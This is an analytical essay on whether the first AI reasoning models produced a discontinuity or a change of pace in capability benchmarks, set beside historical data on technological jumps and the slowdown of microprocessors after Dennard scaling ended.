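When o1 came out in December, it scored 142.7 against an expected 133.0, which put it 1.6 years ahead. o1-mini had already accounted for 0.9 years of that lead. Neither release was a full year ahead of what the record before it implied.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for o1-mini runs from 133.0 to 138.0, so the model may have been anywhere from three to thirteen months ahead. The interval for o1 is narrower and corresponds to a lead of 1.3 to 1.8 years.

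The choice of baseline matters more. The table keeps Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the starting point and changes only the old pace.

| Old pace | Where it comes from | o1-mini ahead by | o1 ahead by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points a year | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, March 2023 to June 2024 | 2.0 years | 3.7 years |
| 6 points a year | All record-setting non-reasoning models, March 2023 to February 2025 | 0.9 years | 1.6 years |
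| 11 points a year | The same kind of model, February 2024 to February 2025 | 0.4 years | 0.6 years |

Another way to measure the gap is to compare Epoch AI's two fitted lines instead of individual models. On the day OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for non-reasoning models at about 132.6. The difference of 4.7 points equals roughly nine months of progress at the old pace. It is smaller than the gap for o1 partly because Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about a point below the line for non-reasoning models.

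None of these estimates comes near AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

People who used only OpenAI's models saw a bigger change. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 129.1, and o1 scored 13.6 points higher four months later. By the same formula, that is 1.9 years ahead of trend. Part of this was OpenAI catching up, since Anthropic already had a model slightly better than that GPT-4o in June.

### The steeper slope

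Reasoning models have gained about 14 points a year since they arrived, compared with 6 a year for earlier models. The next table extends the earlier models' trend past February 2025, where Epoch AI's fit ends, and shows how much of the gap between that trend and reasoning models comes from the initial jump and how much from faster progress since.

| Date | Old trend, extended | Reasoning trend | Gap | Due to the jump | Due to the slope |
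|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 |
| April 2025 | 136.4 | 145.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 | 4.6 |
| September 2025 | 139.0 | 151.4 | 12.4 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| May 2026 | 143.5 | 161.5 | 18.0 | 4.7 | 13.3 |

Within about seven months, the faster pace had added as much progress as the jump. By May 2026, the gap between the new trend and the old one equalled 2.8 years of progress at the old pace, and the faster pace accounted for three-quarters of it. If both trends continued, the gap would reach ten years' worth in 2032, though no single release would have caused a discontinuity close to that size. A forecaster who predicted the jump in mid-2024 but not the faster pace would have been nearly right for a few months but badly wrong after two years.

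The change in slope could still be temporary. Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, points out that labs were scaling up expensive methods from a very low base, which they can't do forever. He also notes that the acceleration began at least 18 months before AI gave researchers much help with programming, so AI-assisted research can't explain it.

So far the pace has held. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for the model OpenAI launched in September 2026. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June, implied about 165 for that month. But this does not show that reasoning training alone can sustain the pace, because OpenAI's base models also improved a great deal in 2026.

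The ECI also has no natural unit, so a one-point gain at 160 may not represent the same improvement as a one-point gain at 130. The overall score hides differences between fields. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics but 164 for software engineering, where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 167.

### What reasoning was worth in training compute

In 2025 Epoch AI sized the same change another way, by asking how much more pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. It calculated this compute-equivalent gain in three steps:

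1. Take a family of models, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fit an S-shaped curve that relates training compute to the score on one test.
2. Read off the compute at which the curve reaches the reasoning model's score.
3. Divide that by the compute of the ordinary model from which the developer probably made the reasoning model.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain from GPT-4o to o1 was about ninefold. Epoch AI repeated the comparison on two mathematics tests and with Anthropic's models, treating Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The results ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain, with a central estimate of about tenfold. The reasoning models probably used less than 20 percent more training compute than the non-reasoning models.

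An invented example shows why the range is so wide. Suppose the ordinary model scores 50 percent and sits exactly on this curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k\log_{10}(C/C_{50})}}$$

$C_{50}$ is the compute at which the score is 50 percent, and $k$ sets how steeply scores rise with compute. The table gives the compute-equivalent gain for two possible scores of the reasoning model.

| Score of the reasoning model | Shallow curve ($k=0.8$) | Middle ($k=1.1$) | Steep curve ($k=1.5$) |
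|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 24× | 10× | 5× |
| 90% | 558× | 99× | 29× |

Researchers estimate $k$ from only a handful of models, so a small error in the curve can change the estimate several-fold. Near the test's maximum score, the estimate becomes almost meaningless. It may also describe a training run that nobody could carry out, since there isn't enough text for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

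Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without an extended chain of thought, so Epoch AI used the Claude models to estimate how much of the gain came from reasoning training and how much from longer thinking. The two contributed about equally. For a tenfold total gain, each would contribute a factor of about 3.2, because the factors multiply. But even without extended thinking, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain attributed to training also came from longer answers.

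Other errors push the estimate in different directions. Epoch AI thinks it may have underestimated the gain from reasoning because it ignored algorithmic progress within the GPT series, which makes the series' curve look steeper than compute alone would. But Anthropic probably also made improvements to Claude 3.7 Sonnet unrelated to reasoning, which the method counts as part of the gain. The models may also have seen some of the test questions in training.

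A tenfold gain equals about 1.7 years of growth in training compute at the old rate of fourfold per year, or just under a year of combined progress in compute and algorithms at elevenfold per year. Even the hundredfold figure equals less than two years of combined progress. These results agree well with the ECI estimates, though both rely on benchmarks of the same kind.

Epoch AI said the gain from reasoning models was plausibly larger than the transformer's, at least on these tests. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues make that look doubtful, since they found that the transformer had a 725-fold advantage at 2023 scale. However, Epoch AI compared benchmark scores, while Gundlach and colleagues measured prediction error.

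### Did the acceleration begin before o1?

Reasoning models do not seem to have caused the acceleration. A separate analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, puts the best-fitting break in the ECI at 8 April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The pace rises at the break from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The 90 percent interval for the date runs from March 2023 to 19 August 2024, so even the latest date is before the first reasoning model. The model o1 was only about four months ahead of a trend rising 15.5 points a year from June 2024.

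The method has a flaw for this purpose, however. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet at the break, so the fit can't contain a jump. If scores really did jump, the method has to move the break earlier to make room for a continuous climb. The two separate lines from the September 2026 data show by how much. They stand 4.7 points apart in September 2024 and have slopes of 6.4 and 14.2, so if we extend the steeper one backwards, they meet:

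$$\frac{4.7}{14.2-6.4} \approx 0.6 \text{ years earlier}$$

That is February 2024. A break in early 2024 is therefore roughly what this method would find even if nothing had changed until September.

The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* found a similar date for the break in METR's data, February or March 2024. In a rerun with some data points left out, 95 percent of the estimated dates fell before mid-May. This single-hinge fit has the same weakness as Epoch AI's. An alternative fit, with one line for models with a chain of thought and another for the rest, looked like good evidence that chains of thought caused the change. Epoch AI put the break in METR's data in October 2024, about eight months later than the post did, using nearly the same numbers.

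The individual scores provide better evidence that something changed before o1. The best non-reasoning score rose by 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then by 11.1 over the next year, up to GPT-4.5. Some of that contrast arises because GPT-4 launched so far ahead that it led for about a year, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. By comparison, o1 led for just over three months. When one model is far ahead, the best score stays flat until others catch up, and the later gains look like an acceleration.

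Non-reasoning models are also an imperfect baseline for measuring the jump, because some may have benefited from the same techniques. A commenter on the forum post recalls that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was so good at programming that people suspected Anthropic had already used RL. DeepSeek trained its V3 model partly on the output of an early version of its reasoning model, R1. If RL and reasoning text were already improving ordinary models, the change reached the frontier in several steps, of which o1 was the most visible.

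Time horizons fit this account better than the ECI does. In the scores that Epoch AI took from METR, GPT-4 has a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet has one of 18.7, so horizons had been doubling about every eight and a half months. At that pace, the expected horizon in September 2024 was about 23 minutes, and o1-preview's was 22. A new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without reasoning training, reached 30 minutes in October. In December, o1 reached 39 minutes, about three months ahead of the old pace. All these measurements have wide error bars (o1's runs from 18 to 84 minutes), but there is no visible jump when the first reasoning model arrives.

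The index also contains earlier steps at least as large. In the extended data, GPT-3.5 scored 118.6 in March 2022, nearly 9 points above any earlier model, compared with a gap of less than 7 between o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scores from 2022 are so uncertain that the true step could have been much smaller, but the ECI doesn't clearly show that o1's step was unusually large. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method behind the index, cautions that real accelerations may be more gradual than a single break.

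### Progress brought forward

Another argument for continuity is that, although scores rose quickly in late 2024, longer thinking only brought forward gains that larger models would have made a year or two later. This follows from how much training researchers had estimated, before 2024, that a given amount of thinking could replace.

GPT-4.5 allows a partial test, because OpenAI made it with far more pretraining and no reasoning training. It scored 137.6 in February 2025, which beat o1-mini's score five and a half months after o1-mini's release but was 5 points below o1's. If the trend for non-reasoning models continued, they would reach o1's score around April 2026, about 16 months after o1.

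These figures support the argument, but I don't think the argument counts against a jump. If o1 brought progress forward by 16 months, that was a small jump.

The argument also assumes that larger models would eventually have matched reasoning models. Some researchers think RL on chains of thought produces abilities that no feasible amount of text prediction would have produced. If they are right about a particular task, the old trend would never have reached the new score, so the jump can't be measured in years of progress on that trend. The ECI can't show whether they are right because it averages over many tasks, but a narrower test might.

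### Larger jumps on single tests

The strongest evidence for a jump comes from competition mathematics. On OTIS Mock AIME, a test modelled on a contest for strong school students, non-reasoning models were improving slowly, and reasoning models scored far above their trend. According to Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget had a compute-equivalent gain about four times as large on this test as on GPQA Diamond.

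ARC-AGI is another strong example. It consists of pattern puzzles somewhat like those in an IQ test, and most people find them fairly easy. Language models did poorly on them until o3, whose results OpenAI presented in December 2024. However, o3 cost more per puzzle than a person would have, especially in its most expensive setting.

The apparent size of such a jump depends on the scale. Suppose models crawl from 1 to 4 percent on some test in four years, and a new model scores 74 percent a year later. In percentage points, the old pace was 0.75 a year, and the new model is about 92 years ahead. But a percentage can't go below 0 or above 100, so equal gains in ability produce small changes near the ends and large ones in the middle. The log-odds of a correct answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, correct for this:

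| Score | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 |
| 4% | −3.18 |
| 74% | 1.05 |

The old pace was then about 0.35 a year, and the new model gained 4.22, which put it about 11 years ahead of the old trend. That would still be a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard. But on a test with 100 questions, the old pace would be based on only three extra correct answers, so the result isn't very reliable. If the starting score had been 2 percent, the same calculation would give 23 years.

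Single tests also exaggerate the jump because people choose which ones to talk about. Test designers often pick questions that current models get wrong, so the first model of a new kind tends to show a sharp rise. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, rose from about 5 to 25 percent during 2025. Over a similar period, the best score on GPQA Diamond rose from 75 to 85 percent. Even in log-odds, the first rise is almost three times as large (1.85 against 0.64). Bengio and colleagues attribute these gains mostly to better techniques, since developers had made them largely without larger training runs.

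At the other extreme, about a tenth of the tests that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no benefit from reasoning. Reasoning models barely beat the earlier trend on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photograph, and on a test of creative writing. Scores on most other tests improved by more than 5 percentage points. How easily answers can be checked explains only part of this pattern, because reasoning models also did better on AidanBench, which asks for creative, open-ended answers. On that test they even beat GPT-4.5, a model known for its writing.

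### A verdict for each measure

By these measurements, the first reasoning models brought a small jump in general capability and a much more important change in the rate of progress. The results differ on some narrower measures.

| Measure | Jump when reasoning models arrived | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | About 0.7 to 1.6 years on the usual baselines | From 6 to 14 points a year |
| METR time horizon | None visible at o1-preview, about three months at o1 | Clearly faster, but the date is uncertain |
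| Competition mathematics | Large | Clearly faster |
| ARC-AGI | Very large, possibly over ten years | Too little earlier progress to tell |
| WeirdML V2 | None found | None found, with little earlier data |
| GeoBench and creative writing | Little or none | Little or none |

The table omits practical work because nobody has a comparable series that begins before September 2024. Evidence from late 2026 suggests that benchmarks overstate how well models do this work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, including the two models with the highest ECI scores. None met the standard the organisation would expect of an employee.

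Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's records of how its staff use AI. In those records, the length of real research tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would imply. Four months of data from one company can't show whether AI progress on practical work sped up in 2024. If it did, the speedup was probably smaller than the one on the ECI, because real tasks often lack the automatic checks that RL for reasoning depends on.

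## How often technologies jump

The first reasoning models put general capability about a year ahead of its trend and then more than doubled the pace of improvement. One case can't show whether that is typical when a field changes its method. AI Impacts spent five years collecting many more cases from older technologies.

### How AI Impacts chose its trends

Between 2015 and 2020 the researchers looked for technologies that might have advanced abruptly. They used their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public, for which they offered a bounty. For each candidate they chose a measure, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per person per day, and gathered historical figures. This gave them 38 trends in about 21 areas, although *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) lists 37 trends in one place.

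AI Impacts extended past progress to each new data point as a straight line or an exponential, depending on the shape of the curve so far. The choice can matter a great deal. Over roughly a thousand years before 1945, explosives went from half to about twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The nuclear bombs of 1945 had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. At a steady yearly increase, that gain would have taken three million years. At an exponential rate of two doublings per thousand years, the roughly eleven doublings needed would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts puts this second figure at about 7,000.

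The researchers found 63 events that put some measure at least ten years ahead of its trend. For 48 of them, the earlier data were too sparse or erratic to show that anything remarkable had happened. Ten of the other fifteen were worth more than a century of progress:

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | over 1,000 |
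| SS Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
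| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconducting temperature | 140 |

AI Impacts' *Cases of Discontinuous Technological Progress* (2014) lists the five jumps worth between ten and a hundred years of progress: the warship HMS Warrior, the Eiffel Tower, the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft, pellets shot into space in 1957, and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper.

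### New methods and bursts of spending

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance once they are cold enough, are a clear case of a new method. From 1911 the record temperature rose by about 0.4 kelvin a year, and physicists took the standard theory of 1957 to rule out anything much above 30 K. In 1986 two researchers found a superconductor near that limit in an unexpected family of materials, ceramics containing copper. A related ceramic, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, worked above 90 K the following year, and the record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year. The first of the new materials was only 26 years ahead of a rather uneven trend, so the big jump had a weaker precursor, as the smooth view predicts, although people had only about a year's notice.

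The SS Great Eastern, which weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, was a product of ambition and money. Its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but too few people wanted to go, and the ship lost money for years. Apparently nobody built a larger ship for forty years. The jump shrinks from about 400 years of progress to between 11 and 13 when measured against the hyperbola that fits Royal Navy ships.

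Nuclear weapons combined the two. They used a new source of energy, and the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than any earlier explosives research. Grace adds that physicists seem to have understood the possibility only once it was worth pursuing on a huge scale, so there was no period of small, cheap attempts. Even so, the bombs were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same amount of destruction.

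The 1919 flight shows how a jump can come from two smooth trends. Aeroplanes matched ships for speed before they could replace them, because they still lacked the range to cross about 1,600 miles of ocean. The Wright brothers' Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of around 30 miles per hour, which the fastest liners did not average until 1909. Had it been able to cross the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of trend. By 1919, when aeroplanes had the range, they were about four times as fast as the record liner, which put them 351 years ahead of trend.

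Grace thinks an observer could have predicted the missile's jump in the same way. A missile that is unpowered for most of its flight must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all, and rocket speeds were rising faster than aeroplane speeds. RL on chains of thought also depended on something else improving first, since it needed base models that sometimes solved problems unaided. Its lead on the ECI, though, was only about a year.

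### Why a third is too high

About 32 percent of the trends had at least one clear jump of more than a century's progress, and such jumps accounted for 14 percent of the progress in the average trend. These figures don't measure how often technologies jump in general, because the researchers looked for technologies that had jumped. They describe their results as a loose upper bound.

The distortion can be large. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 technologies have had a large jump, and researchers hear about half of those 50 but only 5 percent of the other 950. They will study 25 technologies that jumped and about 48 that didn't, and find a rate of 34 percent when the true rate is 5 percent.

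The size of a jump also depends on what is measured. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words. The jump of 2,085 years applies to a 140-character message, and there was no progress for long documents.

Most jumps also occurred in measures that were not the main point of the technology. Sixteen trends tracked a product feature, such as the size of ships, and averaged 4.6 discontinuities each. Six trends closer to the product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton a gin could clean, averaged 0.3, and none of their jumps was large. This fits Christiano's argument that abrupt change is normal in features nobody is trying to improve. But six trends are very few, and features may be easier to measure. Grace leaves open whether jumps become rarer when people put more effort into improving a measure.

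### A less selective survey

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have one and 18 probably didn't. He rated 12 of the discontinuities as big, which is 24 percent of the sample.

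Sempere marked 12 of 50 technologies as big and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would be four of the 50, or 8 percent. A researcher who had worked on the AI Impacts study checked the seven of those 12 that the study had also examined and found that three had produced a large, clear jump. Applying that ratio to all 12 gives about five out of 50. A rate of around a tenth is therefore a better starting point than a third, although it rests on one person's quick reading and seven cases.

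Several critics thought that some of Sempere's examples measured the wrong thing. Petroleum use rose suddenly after about 1850, but that doesn't show that heating or travel suddenly improved. Wartime governments spent heavily on radar, so one would expect rapid progress. Sempere also counted the MOSFET, the type of transistor used in modern chips, as a possible big discontinuity. When it appeared in 1959, it was slower and less reliable than the existing type, and the amount of computing a dollar could buy kept improving at nearly the same rate.

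Readers of Sempere's original post raised a similar objection about GPT-3, which he thought might have been a discontinuity because it had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest language model released a few months earlier. One critic replied that OpenAI had spent more money to move along a known scaling law, so any jump was in investment, not technology. Someone else pointed out that several of AI Impacts' own cases were jumps in investment. The critic agreed, but wanted people to distinguish the two, because outsiders can often see a surge of spending coming and judge whether anyone could afford it. That seems right for forecasting, though a sudden rise in capability is just as hard to prepare for if nobody noticed the spending.

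### How many changes of method caused a jump?

Neither study sorts its cases by whether they involved a new paradigm. The table sorts fifteen changes of method by the verdicts AI Impacts gave them. Deciding what counts as a change of method takes some judgement.

| Effect on the trend | Change of method |
|---|---|
| Clear jump of over a century | Telegraph, transatlantic flight, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons, copper-based superconductors |
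| Possible jump, but the earlier trend is unclear | Balloons, the printing press, Whitney's cotton gin, argon flashes as a light source |
| No clear jump of ten years or more | Radio, optical fibre, penicillin, breech-loading rifles, jet-powered cars, AlexNet |

Five of the fifteen technologies clearly caused a jump, though people had chosen the sample partly for its famous breakthroughs. Three of the five concern the speed of crossing the Atlantic, where a method counted only if it could cross the whole ocean. The other two, nuclear weapons and superconductors, depended on a major change in basic physics.

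AI Impacts looked at the effect of penicillin, one of the most celebrated inventions, on syphilis and found no discontinuity in American cases or deaths. The previous drug already worked, and penicillin seems to have been not much more effective for patients who completed either treatment. Its main advantage was that it was much less unpleasant to take.

Changes of pace were common too. Apart from its effect on the price of books, the printing press most clearly affected the growth of book production, cutting the doubling time from 104 years to 43. The first jet-powered car didn't break the land speed trend, but the record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising 164. By Grace's quick count, 15 of the 38 trends had a fairly sharp change of pace at some point, and in 14 of those, at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. Reasoning models brought a small rise and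 then a much steeper slope, which looks fairly ordinary beside these changes.

### Long waits between steps

AI Impacts recorded only advances equal to at least ten years of progress, so its figures are of little use for studying smaller steps or the quiet periods between them. Business school researchers have studied both directly. According to a popular theory, a technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly while engineers master it, then quickly as people and money arrive, and slowly again as it approaches its limits. If this pattern were reliable, one could see when a paradigm was nearing its limits and expect its replacement to take over then.

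Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tested this in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, using 25 technologies from six markets, including lamps, computer storage and car batteries. For each year, they recorded the best performance of any product on sale. They fitted several smooth curves and their own model, in which performance stays flat for a while and then rises in a step. They then used each model to predict performance in the five most recent years.

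| Model | Typical error, in natural logarithms of performance |
|---|---|
| Flat periods and steps | 0.20 |
| No change at all | 0.24 |
| Logistic S-curve | 0.27 |
| Exponential | 0.45 |

A forecast of no progress beat both smooth curves. When the researchers gave the models more information, such as a technology's age and the number of its rivals, the step model's error fell to 0.13, while the best smooth curve had an error of 0.30. On a percentage measure of error, however, the step model only tied with three of the smooth curves.

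The fitted waiting times and step sizes vary widely between technologies. Optical storage went nearly 11 years on average between improvements, each about 3.6-fold. Magnetic storage improved by about 42 percent every 15 months, so its overall rate of progress was more than twice as fast. AI Impacts would not count either typical step as a discontinuity, because its formula subtracts the years of waiting.

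Some of the flatness comes from how Sood and colleagues measured progress. They counted only products on sale and assumed that nothing improved between announcements, so progress inside laboratories may have been smoother. They also found that technologies with more rivals improved in smaller steps after longer waits. The smaller steps fit the smooth view of a crowded field, but the longer waits favour the stall view.

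A long flat period is not good evidence that a method is exhausted. Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lamps stagnated for almost 20 years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps before a large improvement put them ahead again. OpenAI's base models, excluding GPT-4.5, had a shorter flat period before their loss fell steeply in 2026.

### What carries over to a heavily funded field

Bursts of spending are the easiest source of jumps to assess. When GPT-3 was new, one of Sempere's critics asked what would happen if the United States had secretly run an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He estimated that it would cost about $1 trillion, 10,000 times as much as the largest known AI projects, which cost about $100 million. At the rate training compute was then growing, that increase equalled less than four years of normal growth. At fourfold growth a year it would equal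 about 6.6 years, which is still below AI Impacts' lower threshold. Companies now spend so much on AI that nobody could spend 10,000 times more. At the same fourfold rate, a laboratory that increased its training compute tenfold overnight would gain about 1.7 years.

Jumps from new methods are harder to rule out. A well-funded field is less likely to leave an obvious improvement untried, so AI is probably a poor match for cases such as Whitney's cotton gin or the first aeroplanes. But neither AI Impacts nor Sood and colleagues compared jumps with spending on each technology, so we can't tell from their data how much funding reduces the chance of a jump. The history of superconductors also suggests that researchers may neglect a possibility because their best theory seems to exclude it, and more money would not necessarily change their minds.

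The historical rates are also a poor guide to when a jump will happen. Clear jumps of over a century of progress came about once in a thousand years of the average trend, but those years include long stretches in which hardly anything changed. Sempere counted from 1750, or from a technology's beginning if that was later, and got about 1 percent a year for technologies that ever have a big jump. For AI, he raised this to perhaps 2 percent a year and gave a 30 percent chance that AI ever has a large, clear jump, but admitted that he had no principled method for the adjustment. One of his critics accepted 24 percent as reasonable for a big discontinuity at some time in a technology's history, but defended 5 percent for one around the point where AI reaches roughly human level. Both numbers could be right, since a jump at one particular moment is much less likely than a jump at any time.

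## Microprocessors after the end of Dennard scaling

The surveys of older technologies mostly examined whether performance jumped after an invention. Microprocessors, the chips that run a computer's programs, are a well-documented case of an established source of gains running out. For about thirty years, shrinking a chip's parts made almost every program faster. This general speedup stopped between about 2004 and 2006. The industry tests its products thoroughly, so we can trace the effect on several kinds of performance.

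### Smaller and faster without more heat

A chip computes with transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) shows what happens when engineers divide all of a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, $\kappa$, which also requires multiplying the concentration of impurities in the silicon by $\kappa$. The last column uses a factor of 1.4, which is about the change from one generation of chips to the next.

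| Quantity | Change | With $\kappa = 1.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Length, width and thickness | $1/\kappa$ | 0.71× |
| Voltage | $1/\kappa$ | 0.71× |
| Switching delay | $1/\kappa$ | 0.71× |
| Power per circuit | $1/\kappa^2$ | 0.5× |
| Area per circuit | $1/\kappa^2$ | 0.5× |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1× |

The researchers made test transistors with $\kappa = 5$, shortening the channel that carries the current from five thousandths of a millimetre to one thousandth. The electrical behaviour closely matched their predictions.

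Power per unit of area matters because a chip turns power into heat, and a cooling system can remove only so much heat from each square millimetre. The power that a chip uses for switching is:

$$P = \alpha C V^2 f$$

Here $\alpha$ is the activity (the share of circuits that switch in each clock cycle), $C$ is the capacitance (the charge stored per volt), $V$ is the voltage and $f$ is the clock frequency, or cycles per second. Shrinking a circuit divides $C$ by $\kappa$ and $V^2$ by $\kappa^2$, and lets $f$ rise by $\kappa$:

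$$P' = \alpha \cdot \frac{C}{\kappa} \cdot \frac{V^2}{\kappa^2} \cdot \kappa f = \frac{P}{\kappa^2}$$

With each generation, engineers could therefore fit twice as many transistors into the same area and run them 40 percent faster without producing more heat.

Moore's law is the separate observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019) notes that the popular press wrongly used the name for the combined effect of Moore's law, Dennard scaling and better chip design. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law could not have held for decades without Dennard scaling, because the extra transistors would eventually have melted the chip. But engineers kept adding transistors after Dennard scaling ended, although they couldn't use them all at once. According to *Climbing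 down Charney's ladder* (2020), an article on climate modelling, more than half of a chip's surface often has to stay switched off at any moment.

### Why voltages stopped falling

A transistor should be off when its control voltage is below a certain threshold, but a little current still leaks through. The leakage depends on the threshold, $V_t$:

$$I_{\text{leak}} \propto 10^{-V_t/S}$$

Lowering the threshold by $S$ lets ten times as much current leak through. $S$ depends on temperature and doesn't shrink with the transistor. In an ordinary transistor at room temperature, it can't be less than about 60 millivolts. If $S$ is 100 millivolts, for example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 volts increases the leakage a hundredfold. Dennard and colleagues reported in 1974 that $S$ would not scale and considered this a particular concern for small memory circuits.

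Leakage did little harm while thresholds were high. As thresholds fell and chips came to hold hundreds of millions of transistors, leakage used a growing share of the power. Engineers could have kept the threshold high and lowered only the supply voltage, but a transistor switches slowly when its supply voltage is barely above its threshold. Supply voltages therefore levelled off at around one volt.

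The power formula shows what this meant for clock speeds. The table again uses $\kappa = 1.4$ and ignores leakage.

| Engineers' choice for the next generation | Power per circuit | Power per unit of area |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the voltage and speed up the clock by 1.4 | 0.5× | 1× |
| Keep the voltage and speed up the clock by 1.4 | 1× | 2× |
| Keep both the voltage and the clock speed | 0.71× | 1.4× |

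At a fixed voltage, three generations of faster clocks would make a chip produce eight times as much heat per square millimetre. Even at a fixed clock speed, the heat per square millimetre would rise unless engineers made the transistors switch less often or left part of the chip idle.

The industry had little room for more heat when Dennard scaling ended, because heat per unit of area had already risen more than thirtyfold between 1985 and 2005. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, by Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, acknowledges that the industry had never followed Dennard's rules completely. For years chips ran on five volts however small their transistors became, and designers raised clock speeds faster than the transistors alone allowed.

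The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) says clock speeds stalled mainly because higher speeds required more power than made economic sense. Faster chips were still possible, and the council mentions a 4.7 GHz chip (4.7 billion cycles per second) as a likely exception.

### How much single programs slowed down

The standard measure of the change is single-thread performance, which is how fast a chip runs one program as a single sequence of instructions. *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), the opening chapter of John Hennessy and David Patterson's textbook, tracks it with integer benchmarks published by SPEC, an industry body.

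| Period | Growth in performance per year | Doubling time | Growth in clock speed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | under 15% |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | almost 40% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | under 2% |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | under 2% |
| From 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years | under 2% |

Performance rose about eightfold between 2003 and 2015. At 52 percent a year, it would have risen about 150-fold. The end of Dennard scaling was only one cause of the slowdown. Hennessy and Patterson attribute the fast growth after 1986 largely to better chip design, and the slowdown after 2003 partly to individual programs having too few instructions that a chip could carry out at the same time. The first drop, after 2003, only returned growth to its pace before 1986. Growth nearly stopped more than a decade after clock speeds levelled off.

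Preshing (2012), in *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance*, found almost the same break in 5,052 test results from 715 processor models. Mainstream performance rose 52 percent a year between 1996 and 2004 (28-fold in total) and 21 percent a year over the next eight years (4.6-fold). He drew the trend line by eye. A known weakness of the data is that some compilers, the programs that translate code for a chip, automatically spread work over several processors, so he removed the six tests that seemed to benefit most.

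The worst of these tests was libquantum. Wang, Furman and colleagues (2024), in *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts*, found that no other test in the 2006 suite had a comparable influence on the overall score. Better compilers raised libquantum scores 18-fold on one Intel design without any change to the chip. Since the overall score is the geometric mean of twelve tests, that alone would lift it by 27 percent:

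$$18^{1/12} \approx 1.27$$

Newer figures are higher than 3.5 percent a year. Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) estimates growth for desktop-class computers at about 26 percent a year in the 1990s, 14 percent in the 2000 and 2007 series of results, and 10.5 percent since 2017. These are averages over the systems that manufacturers tested, whereas Hennessy and Patterson follow the leading chips, so we can't conclude that progress recovered. At either rate, performance now takes at least seven years to double. SPEC's retirement of its 2017 benchmark in November 2026 will complicate later comparisons, because a new suite has replaced it.

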